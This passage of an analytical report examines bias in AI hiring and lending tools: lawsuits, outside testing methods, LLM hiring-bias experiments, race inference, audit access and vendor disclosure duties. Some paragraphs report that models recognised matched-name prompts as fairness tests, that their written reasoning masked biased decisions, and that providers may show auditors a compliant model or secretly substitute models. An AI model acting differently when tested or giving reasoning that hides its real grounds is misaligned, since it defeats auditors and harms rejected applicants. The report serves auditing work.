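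California's employment regulations, however, give companies some reason to test for bias, because evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to their defence against a discrimination claim. A company that relies on its test results in court will probably have to disclose the data behind them, but it can look at the results before deciding whether to use them. An employer that has never seen its vendor's tests cannot do this, so it needs its own tests or a contractual right to the vendor's. CDF Labor Law (2026) recommends negotiating for that right and for access to applicants' scores.

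Workday's contracts let it release customers' data if a court orders it to, but the court held in May that Workday did not control the data, because it could not demand it from customers whenever it wished. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for it. The data still exists, and the court urged everyone to cooperate, but more than 11,500 organisations use the software, and subpoenaing even a fraction of them would be expensive.

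California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, which should prevent some evidence from disappearing before anyone asks for it. Four years may be too short for slow cases such as Arroyo's, in which almost ten years passed between the refusal and the appeal ruling. Mobley's lawyers had not sent any subpoenas three months after receiving the customer list, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Judge Lin wrote that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they would invest enough in the case.

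Other deployers may also learn nothing from discovery. Courts often issue *protective orders*, which restrict confidential material to the lawyers, experts and others involved in a case. An expert could find a serious flaw in a ranking model without being allowed to tell the employers that use it. If the parties settle, the evidence may never come out at trial.

### Lawsuits without federal support

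The federal government used to help plaintiffs in these cases. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. The Justice Department backed the tenants against SafeRent and, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, asked the Second Circuit to revive the claims against CoreLogic.

Both agencies must now follow the executive order of 23 April 2025 against disparate-impact liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Losing their help matters most when a system is opaque, because a federal agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anybody sues, and does not have to recruit thousands of applicants to justify the cost. The agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination, but an employer that bought a biased ranking system often did not intend to discriminate.

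The order did not change the employment and housing statutes, and it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Judge Lin approved the notice to older applicants three weeks after the order. In 2026 the Second Circuit still applied the usual disparate-impact test to Arroyo's claim, though she lost. Employers and landlords lack the new protection that the rewritten Regulation B gives lenders. State agencies can enforce state law, and California's regulations apply whatever the EEOC does.

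However, private plaintiffs will have to pay for more of the evidence themselves. Few rejected applicants have lost enough money to justify hiring statisticians and sending subpoenas to hundreds of employers. If Judge Lin refuses to certify the classes and decertifies the age collective, most people in the Workday case will have claims that cost more to prove than they are worth.

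## What a deployer can test from outside

A deployer can learn how a purchased system treats people without a lawsuit, using records of its own decisions. If the contract allows test applications, the deployer also has black-box access, which means it can choose what to submit and see the results. An employer in this position can find many disparities, though it often cannot explain or fix them.

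### Comparing groups and matching applications

The simplest test uses only the employer's records. The employer counts how many men and women the software scored and how many of each passed, then compares the rates. The resulting impact ratio reflects the employer's own applicants and cutoff, whereas a vendor's test usually does not. But the applicants differ in many ways besides sex, so the employer cannot tell from a low ratio alone what caused it.

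In a matched test, an employer submits two versions of each of several hundred CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the software advances only the man's version much more often than only the woman's, the names are the cause, because nothing else differed. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent employers over 83,000 applications. A distinctively Black name made an employer 2.1 percentage points less likely to get in touch.

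A system can pass a matched test and still have a disparate impact. The health-care tool that predicted patients' costs did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left the score unchanged. A CV ranker that marks people down for career breaks would give a man and a woman with the same unbroken career the same score, but could still reject more women. The employer can test for this by adding a break to one copy of each CV. If the scores fall, the employer can check how many of its male and female applicants have such breaks.

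The employer should also submit the same CV more than once to see how much scores vary by chance. In Privacy International's tests of Talenteria, the same CV received scores as much as 1.7 points apart, so a one-point gap between one man's score and one woman's could have been due to chance.

A fixed set of test CVs also helps with monitoring. If women's selection rate falls in March, the cause could be a change in the applicants or in the software. The employer can rerun the CVs it tested in January. If their scores have moved by more than the usual variation, the software has changed.

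### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The standard formula for the number of people an employer needs in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the employer an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With rates of 0.20 and 0.16:

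*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,443

The employer therefore needs roughly 1,450 men and 1,450 women. A firm that receives 300 applications a year, half from each sex, would take almost ten years to collect that many, and its vendor would have changed the software many times by then. With one year's applications, the firm would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the gap. For an 80 per cent chance, women's selection rate would have to fall to about 9 per cent, a ratio of 0.44. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a firm is very weak evidence that its tool is fair.

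The problem is worse for smaller groups. If a tenth of applicants are Black and the rates are again 20 and 16 per cent, the employer needs about 7,500 applicants, 750 of them Black. Even with an unlimited number of white applicants, the employer would still need about 660 Black applicants.

Small samples can also mislead auditors about which group a model disadvantages. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia. The model actually disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points, but more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 per cent of samples of 500, suggested that it disadvantaged white people. The simulation retrained the model for each round, which added variation, so auditors of one fixed model would misidentify the disadvantaged group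 less often.

An auditor can use fewer queries by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested this approach against a legal tolerance (a maximum permitted gap). For systems close to the tolerance, the audit often reached no clear result within a realistic number of queries. Seeing scores as well as yes-or-no decisions sometimes reduced the number of queries substantially, but helped little in these close cases.

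Matched tests are much more practical for a small employer because it can make as many pairs as it likes. Only pairs with different decisions count towards the gap. If the tool advances only the man in 6 per cent of pairs and only the woman in 2 per cent, the gap is again four points, but the employer needs about 390 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the tool is more erratic and those figures are 12 and 8 per cent, the employer needs about 980 pairs.

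### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers have run large matched tests on the kinds of language models that vendors build into hiring products. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models whether to call applicants about entry-level US jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) covers the scores models gave candidates in Japan. Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a suitable salary. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had models compare two equally qualified people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked for ratings, decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage.

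| Experiment | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to April 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for gender | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Later models had no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80 |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | 5, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,976 pairs | Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, though one model's gap was not significant |
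| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each | Average salary estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for men |
| Castleman and colleagues | 9, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | CVs written for 186 job descriptions | When they had to choose, several models picked white men least often. GPT-5 was nearly even |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing |

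The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. An upgrade could therefore reverse a bias, so an employer cannot rely on a study of last year's model. A tool that favours women or Black applicants is still a legal problem, because it treats other people worse on the basis of their sex or race.

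The task also matters. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked about callbacks, but a DeepSeek model gave men higher salary estimates in an experiment by Keita and colleagues. The salary experiment also varied the wording, though, using words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. In a test on 300 CVs where both versions had the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Part of the salary experiment's main result is therefore a response to the wording, so an employer that wants to measure the effect of a name should change only the name.

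Realistic detail can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found little bias with a plain prompt. When they added a company's name, its description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. This happened even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for these decisions, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

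Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is the most relevant to current models, and their hiring estimates were precise enough to rule out ranking penalties as large as those reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. But they used minimal prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field, so a product with a long prompt and a real company's job description could behave differently. They also found two problems that could mislead an employer. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places in a ranking, as large an effect as any difference between groups. The models also always declared a tie when they ranked identical profiles under different names, and they usually identified such a request as a fairness test when asked its purpose. An employer testing a ranking tool should vary the order of candidates and mix its matched CVs with others of different quality.

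An average gap near zero can also hide arbitrary treatment. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers within about 15 per cent of the pairs that Gao and colleagues used (3,643 of 24,024), although the net gap was only three points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly one million CV summaries from four models. Changing the name sometimes changed how a model described the candidate's fit for the job, which then affected a simulated hiring decision, but no group consistently gained. Some people could therefore lose an interview because of their name even if the impact ratio were 1. An employer can detect this by counting the pairs that receive different decisions, after allowing for how often identical CVs do too.

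Employers can also test whether a tool recognises good candidates, which matters if they have to show that its scores are related to the job. Castleman and colleagues took a CV that met a job's requirements and added or removed one to three qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50 to 59 per cent of pairs that differed by a single qualification, mostly because it declined to choose. These figures are probably optimistic, because the models did worse on real CVs. The test also does not measure whether the qualifications predict good work. An employer needs data on the people it hired to establish that.

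### When an employer does not know its applicants' race

To compare outcomes between groups, a deployer needs to know who belongs to which group, and many do not have this information. Lenders and insurers often use surnames and addresses to estimate how likely a person is to belong to each racial group, as Colorado's draft tests for life insurers would have required. The accuracy of this method depends on how distinctive the surnames are and how segregated the area is, so an error rate measured in one population may not hold in another.

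Errors in assigning race can make a gap look smaller or larger. The courier company in the New York example selected 200 of 500 white applicants and 140 of 500 Black applicants, a ratio of selection rates of 0.70. The table shows what the company would find if it did not know the applicants' race and assigned each person to the most likely group.

| | Selection rate of people labelled white | Selection rate of people labelled Black | Ratio |
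|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40% | 28% | 0.70 |
| A random fifth of each group gets the wrong label | 37.6% | 30.4% | 0.81 |
| 100 Black applicants in mostly white areas, 40 of them selected, get the label "white" | 40% | 25% | 0.63 |

In the second row, random errors mix the two groups and lift the ratio above the four-fifths threshold. In the third, the mislabelled people were more successful than other Black applicants, so the estimate exaggerates the gap.

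The third pattern is a realistic concern because, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the errors are strongly correlated with race. The paper attributes this partly to the census undercounting minority groups and to its surname files omitting many rarer minority surnames. The method also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that they are related and that this makes the estimates systematically inaccurate. It proposes a correction based on voter registration lists.

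An employer can reduce the problem by using the probabilities directly instead of giving each person one label. Somebody with a 70 per cent probability of being Black then counts as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of an applicant from other groups. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that probabilities can give unbiased estimates in some cases where fixed labels would not. But the usual calculation still relies on a strong assumption, set out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded details. A tool that treated Black and white neighbours called Smith differently would violate this assumption, so the estimate would be least reliable when the discrimination was most direct.

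Surnames and addresses don't help estimate disability. A matched test avoids this problem because the tester decides what each CV reveals. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a CV lowered its ranking by GPT-4. An employer could run the same test without asking any applicant about their health.

Another organisation that holds the demographic data may not need to hand over individual records. Zaccour and colleagues tested tables of totals for each group, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. With more than 5,000 people, the tables gave reliable results even under strong privacy protection. A bank that cannot send its applicants' ethnic origin to a vendor might still be able to share such a table.

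### What access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives the fullest case against relying on outside tests. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they may miss failures elsewhere. They cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and the explanations they infer for the system's behaviour are often wrong. Outside tests can establish that a problem exists but do little to help fix it. The paper recommends giving testers access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer built it.

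*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access has its own advantages. It provides evidence of how the actual system behaves, and the same tests work on any type of model and are easy to repeat. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

Whether outputs are enough to test for discrimination depends on the legal question. Several hundred matched CVs will often reveal a four-point gap caused by applicants' names. Such a gap appears among ordinary applicants, whereas several of the arguments for internal access concern rare failures, such as prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. An applicant who has to prove that a tool causes a disparate impact can therefore get much of the evidence from outputs alone. Internal access matters more for finding a less discriminatory alternative, because outputs do not show what other models the vendor could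 have trained. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in the open models they could modify to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, by altering how the models represent race and gender internally. An employer with black-box access could not have made that change, although it could have measured the original gap.

Outside tests also leave the cause partly unknown. An employer can change one detail at a time and find that a name or a career break lowers the score of the CVs it tested. But the employer can't tell whether the model learned this from past hiring decisions, internet text or later training, which a developer would want to know before retraining it.

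Auditors with small budgets may learn more by choosing test cases more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that selects the most informative queries for a fairness audit of a language model. But *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. The two are compatible because the proof covers the worst case, and real models may be more predictable. Still, an employer can't assume that a method that saved queries on one system will do so on another.

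Auditors who want more than black-box access mostly depend on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals, training data and developers' own test results as highly limited, even for outside experts who assess the leading AI companies. An ordinary employer has less influence over its vendor than these experts have over the companies they assess.

### Whether the test reflects the system in use

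A model may have seen the test CVs during training, and could then give better answers on them than on new ones. A tester without the training data cannot check whether this happened. Public collections of CVs, which several of the experiments used, carry this risk. An employer can largely avoid it by following Castleman and colleagues in writing new CVs for its own job postings, and by writing a fresh set for each round of tests.

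It is harder to be sure that the version tested is the version in use. A vendor may update its software the week after a test, or run trial accounts on a different model from paid ones. *Fairness Auditing* describes earlier work showing that a dishonest company can present a compliant model to an auditor and then deploy another. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, add that audits are weaker when the provider can recognise the test queries, and propose a way to hide those queries.

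The same doubt applies to the model companies that supply vendors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, which customers would find hard to detect from outputs alone. Detection has improved since. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a 10 per cent substitution with a few hundred requests, costing cents, and it raised no excessive false alarms on 26 honest services. However, the tester must score the answers locally. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares the service with an authentic copy that the tester runs. A software firm could do this with an openly available model, but an employer that has bought a closed CV ranker has no copy to compare it with.

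That employer can still submit its test CVs through the account that handles real applications, after agreeing with the vendor how to keep them out of its hiring records. If the results differ from the trial account's by more than the usual variation, the employer has good reason to ask the vendor which version of the system each account uses.

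## What developers hand over, compared across the regimes

An employer may have no legal right to learn from its vendor which version of a system it is using. The table compares what each regime requires developers to supply. "Required" means the developer must supply the item. "Conditional" means the duty has a qualifier or covers only some developers or situations. "Absent" means the developer has no such duty. "Needed" marks items that deployers must have, or that their supervisors expect them to have, even though the developer may withhold them.

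| | Colorado | EU AI Act | GDPR | New York City | US lending | US insurance | US health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent (needed) | Absent (needed) | Required |
| Description of training data | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent (needed) | Absent | Required |
| Test results by group | Absent | Conditional | Absent | Absent (needed) | Absent | Absent (needed) | Conditional |
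| Reasons for individual outputs | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Absent (needed) | Absent (needed) | Absent |
| Sources of personal data | Conditional | Absent | Conditional | Absent (needed) | Absent (needed) | Absent (needed) | Absent |
| Version and change notices | Required | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent (needed) | Conditional |
| Logs | Absent | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
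| Right to run tests | Absent | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent (needed) | Absent (needed) | Absent |
| Notice of withheld information | Conditional | Absent | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Conditional |

The GDPR entries cover what a credit agency owes to the applicant or to an authority, because the agency owes nothing to the lender, its customer. The insurance column combines the strictest state rules. The health-care column describes the labels that developers must provide until 28 December 2026.

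Only five of the 63 entries are "required", and the two for health care are about to lapse. One reason is that lawmakers can regulate some companies more easily than others. The EU controls what companies may sell in its market, and the US health department controlled a certificate that record-software suppliers needed, so both could give orders to developers. New York City has power over local employers, and bank supervisors work mainly through banks. The city and the supervisors therefore demand a result from the deployer and leave it to negotiate with the developer for the information, which is why "needed" appears so often under lending and insurance.

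All five unqualified duties concern descriptions: what the product is for, who was in the training data, and what has changed. A developer would write much of this anyway to sell the product. Duties to supply group results and individual reasons, which could expose a fault or help a plaintiff, are always qualified. No regime gives an ordinary deployer an unqualified right to logs or test access, which it could use to check the developer's descriptions.

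Colorado requires developers to tell deployers what information they are withholding. This takes a developer almost no effort, and a deployer that knows what is missing can ask again or buy a different system. But the duty does not cover bias results.

### What model companies publish

Many vendors build on models from a few large companies and cannot pass on what those companies keep secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship model. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself and its use. One covers disclosure of the five main sources of licensed training data. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

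The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. The researchers had rewritten the indicators since 2024, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training.

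Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a vendor cannot tell whether a model that did well on a test had been trained on the questions.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Demand from business customers may explain the gap, though companies with well-documented data may also find it easier to sell to businesses. The index measures only what companies publish, and they may tell large customers more in confidence.

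### What vendors tell purchasers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues graded 39 completed sheets and interviewed ten public officials and nine people from vendors.

Sixteen of the sheets earned top marks for explaining what the product was for and where it should not be used. But 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data, and 21 gave no performance results. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. The FactSheet is voluntary, but vendors' answers look much like what the law requires, with plenty of description and little evidence. The "required" entries in the table may therefore mostly cover information that vendors already provide voluntarily.

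Vendors had reason to be guarded because the coalition publishes many of the sheets and competitors can request government records. A private purchaser might get fuller answers. Officials who used the sheet to start a conversation also said they learned more later. In the meantime, agencies often relied on SOC 2 or ISO certificates, which cover an organisation's security and management practices. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for bias or for how well a product suits a particular use.

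Several vendors said they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer because another company had made the model. This fits research on AI supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites work by Widder and Nafus, who found that guidelines on responsible AI often assume central control that engineers in these chains do not have. *AI Supply Chains* reports that errors in explanations passed between companies grow as a chain gets longer or draws on more components. A useful disclosure duty would therefore also require the vendor to run tests or demand answers from its own supplier.

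### What the contracts promise

Deployers can try to fill the gaps by contract, but standard terms offer them little. Every generative AI provider examined in *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) disclaimed warranties about performance, errors and fitness for purpose. Each also reserved the right to change the service without notice, but promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) identifies recurring clauses in AI providers' terms that cap liability and require the customer to indemnify the provider.

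Suppose a vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fees. An employer that pays $20,000 a year and loses a $500,000 discrimination claim could recover at most $20,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor's scoring rule entirely caused the discrimination. Colorado's ban on shifting liability for discrimination might apply to this cap, because it covers any clause that has the effect of an indemnity.

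Contracts also rarely protect a deployer against changes to the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the public terms and documentation of six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Some providers promise notice in their documentation, which they can edit at any time. OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, with exceptions for safety and compliance, but it gave three months for GPT-4.1. Mistral also promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the change in a changelog.

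Facchini repeated one experiment over 13 months to see whether such changes affect discrimination. Models decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up, with only the founders' gender, origin and university varied. Every model favoured founders from elite universities. GPT-4.1's name stayed the same for the year, but its average gap fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 and its overall pattern of bias changed.

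When a new DeepSeek model replaced the old one, the bias shifted from how much money founders received to whether they received any. Among the founders it funded, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A fund that monitored only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. These tests covered investment decisions, and large customers may negotiate better terms than the public ones. But a hiring vendor that rents a model on standard terms faces the same risk.

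Colorado requires developers to give notice of an update only if they know, or reasonably should know, its likely effects. A vendor might therefore not owe its customers a notice when its supplier changes a model without telling it.

A deployer may need permission to run its own tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that six had terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it expressly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing uses. The broader clauses probably do not stop an employer from checking a CV ranker for bias, because the employer is not building a rival product, but a cautious lawyer might advise against the test. None of the nine providers lets outsiders confirm that the model it currently serves is the one in its published safety tests. Such confirmation is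 technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a code calculated from its contents.

There is less evidence on how often purchasers obtain audit rights, but insurance regulators have heard that these rights are hard to get. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that organisations negotiate for audit rights, test information, notice of material changes and a clear remedy for broken promises. It also warns that a contract cannot change a company's role under the Act.

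### The least a deployer needs

Developers often object to disclosure as if it meant handing over the model. The information each duty calls for is much narrower.

For a *notice*, the deployer needs the system's name, version and purpose, and the categories and sources of the personal data the system uses. The deployer can write the rest itself.

An *explanation* requires facts about one person's result: the main factors behind it, what the system recorded for each, and the reference point the vendor used to measure their effect. The recorded values matter because a system can misread a CV before it scores anything. An applicant whose two years in a job were recorded as two months needs to see "two months" to catch the error. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for hiring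 systems that use another company's model. They divide such a system into five stages, from extracting facts from the CV to the recruiter's final decision, and ask whether the developer has tested for bias throughout. The deployer also needs some evidence that the stated reasons are true. The vendor may have to use the model's weights to work out the reasons, but it can hand over the reasons without the weights.

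For *human review*, Colorado's act already sets out a minimum. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. Under the act, this does not require disclosing source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The reviewer also needs the original evidence, such as the CV, which the deployer usually has.

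*Bias testing* requires more data, mostly about people the deployer has already assessed. The deployer needs every score, including scores for applicants the software removed before a recruiter saw the list, and the date of each version change. It should also have permission to submit test applications, and the vendor's own results by group, with the sample sizes, the cutoff and a description of the people tested.

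None of these items requires the vendor to disclose weights or source code. But correcting a bias at its source requires access to the model's internals, and deployers that try to reduce bias without it may achieve little. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, simulated a college that had bought a system to predict which students would drop out and could not alter the model. They tried six ways of making the results fairer on 168,550 student records from Ontario. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

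The difficulty is partly mathematical, because when groups succeed at different rates, no adjustment can make predicted probabilities equally accurate for every group and also equalise both error rates and selection rates. The college also could not change what the model predicted or which data it used. A deployer in this position needs a vendor that has to investigate and offer a corrected version with new test results, but it does not need the model's weights itself.

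### Objections to disclosure

Vendors mainly object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. One vendor interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". This is a fair concern about prompts, formulas and perhaps the names of data suppliers, since a company will invest less in better ways to predict defaults if rivals can copy them at once. It is a poor reason to withhold selection rates by group, a version number or a known limitation, which do not show how to build the product. The reasons for individual decisions fall in between, because a rival that collected enough of them could work out a simple formula. But a contract can limit how a customer uses these reasons, and a rejected applicant who learns only one set poses little threat.

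Vendors may also want to keep bias results secret to avoid lawsuits, because a bad result is very useful to a plaintiff but of little use to a competitor. Lawmakers who treat such results as trade secrets would be protecting vendors from lawsuits rather than from copying. To encourage honest testing, lawmakers could limit how plaintiffs may use the results, as long as deployers still receive them.

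Applicants who know the factors cannot easily fake a licence or ten years of repaid loans, though some vendors fear they will manipulate their scores. If adding a few words to a CV raises a score, the score was already a weak measure of ability, and the employer should want to know that.

The cost to small developers is a better objection. A $60,000 bias test works out at $200 per customer for a vendor with 300 customers, but $10,000 per customer for a vendor with six. Smaller companies can still be open. Writer and AI21 Labs joined IBM in the index's top group, which averaged 78 points, ahead of Google and Meta. But a start-up may lack enough data to test for bias at all. The rules could reasonably let it answer "not tested", as the US health-care labels partly did. That answer costs nothing, and a customer could weigh it against the price.

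Developers also say that they do not know how customers will use a product, and the evidence supports them. When Facchini varied the type of business in the pitch, the size of the gap changed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in five of the six models, although its direction stayed the same. A vendor's test on sales jobs may likewise show that a problem exists without showing how large it will be for nurses. The vendor should still publish results for several cutoffs and kinds of job, even though it does not know local conditions, and the deployer should test its own use.

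The remaining objection is that nobody reads the documents. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues "I don't care about the programming" and wanted to know only whether a product solved the problem. Others lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers. This is a strong argument against long reports, such as model companies' safety documents, which can run to more than 200 pages. A one-page form with the same ten figures for every product would be easier to use, because a purchaser could compare two products, or notice an empty box, without understanding how either works. Documents can also matter later, even if nobody read them at the time of purchase, because a court can compare a vendor's written claim with what its tests showed.

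### Alternatives to documents

*Test access* gives a deployer evidence about the system it actually uses, even if the vendor has never looked for bias. A large bank can run these tests but a landlord with 40 flats cannot, and neither can fix the problems that testing reveals. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. Extending it to deployers that test the systems they buy would remove a contractual obstacle with little burden on vendors, which could still limit the number of requests.

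With *independent certification*, one examiner tests a product for all its customers, which suits small deployers best. The examiner can also see weights and training data in confidence. The settlement over SafeRent's tenant scores uses a version of this idea. But New York City's audits show the risk of letting the audited company choose and pay the auditor. A certificate also describes only one version on one date. Facchini would require a new audit when the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule, and would have providers identify the version behind every response. Without both measures, a certificate may describe a product that is no longer in use.

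*Regulators' access to vendors* is the best option for handling genuine secrets. An insurance regulator can inspect a formula that no insurer would see, and can notice the same fault at 50 companies. However, it may have few staff able to examine models, and its findings help deployers only if it shares them.

*Barring uses that nobody can explain* puts the most pressure on vendors. US credit law already has the effect of such a bar on paper, and Colorado's August draft would extend it to other decisions. A bar does not address disparities between groups, since a lender can explain every refusal accurately and still refuse one group far more often. It might also encourage vendors to supply plausible reasons instead of true ones, so the reasons need to be tested for accuracy. It can also exclude a system that is more accurate, or fairer, than the people it replaces. That drawback seems acceptable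 for loans and jobs, where a rejected person needs reasons to challenge a mistake. It would not be acceptable for a sepsis alert that reliably saved lives, because a doctor can examine the patient before acting on the alert.
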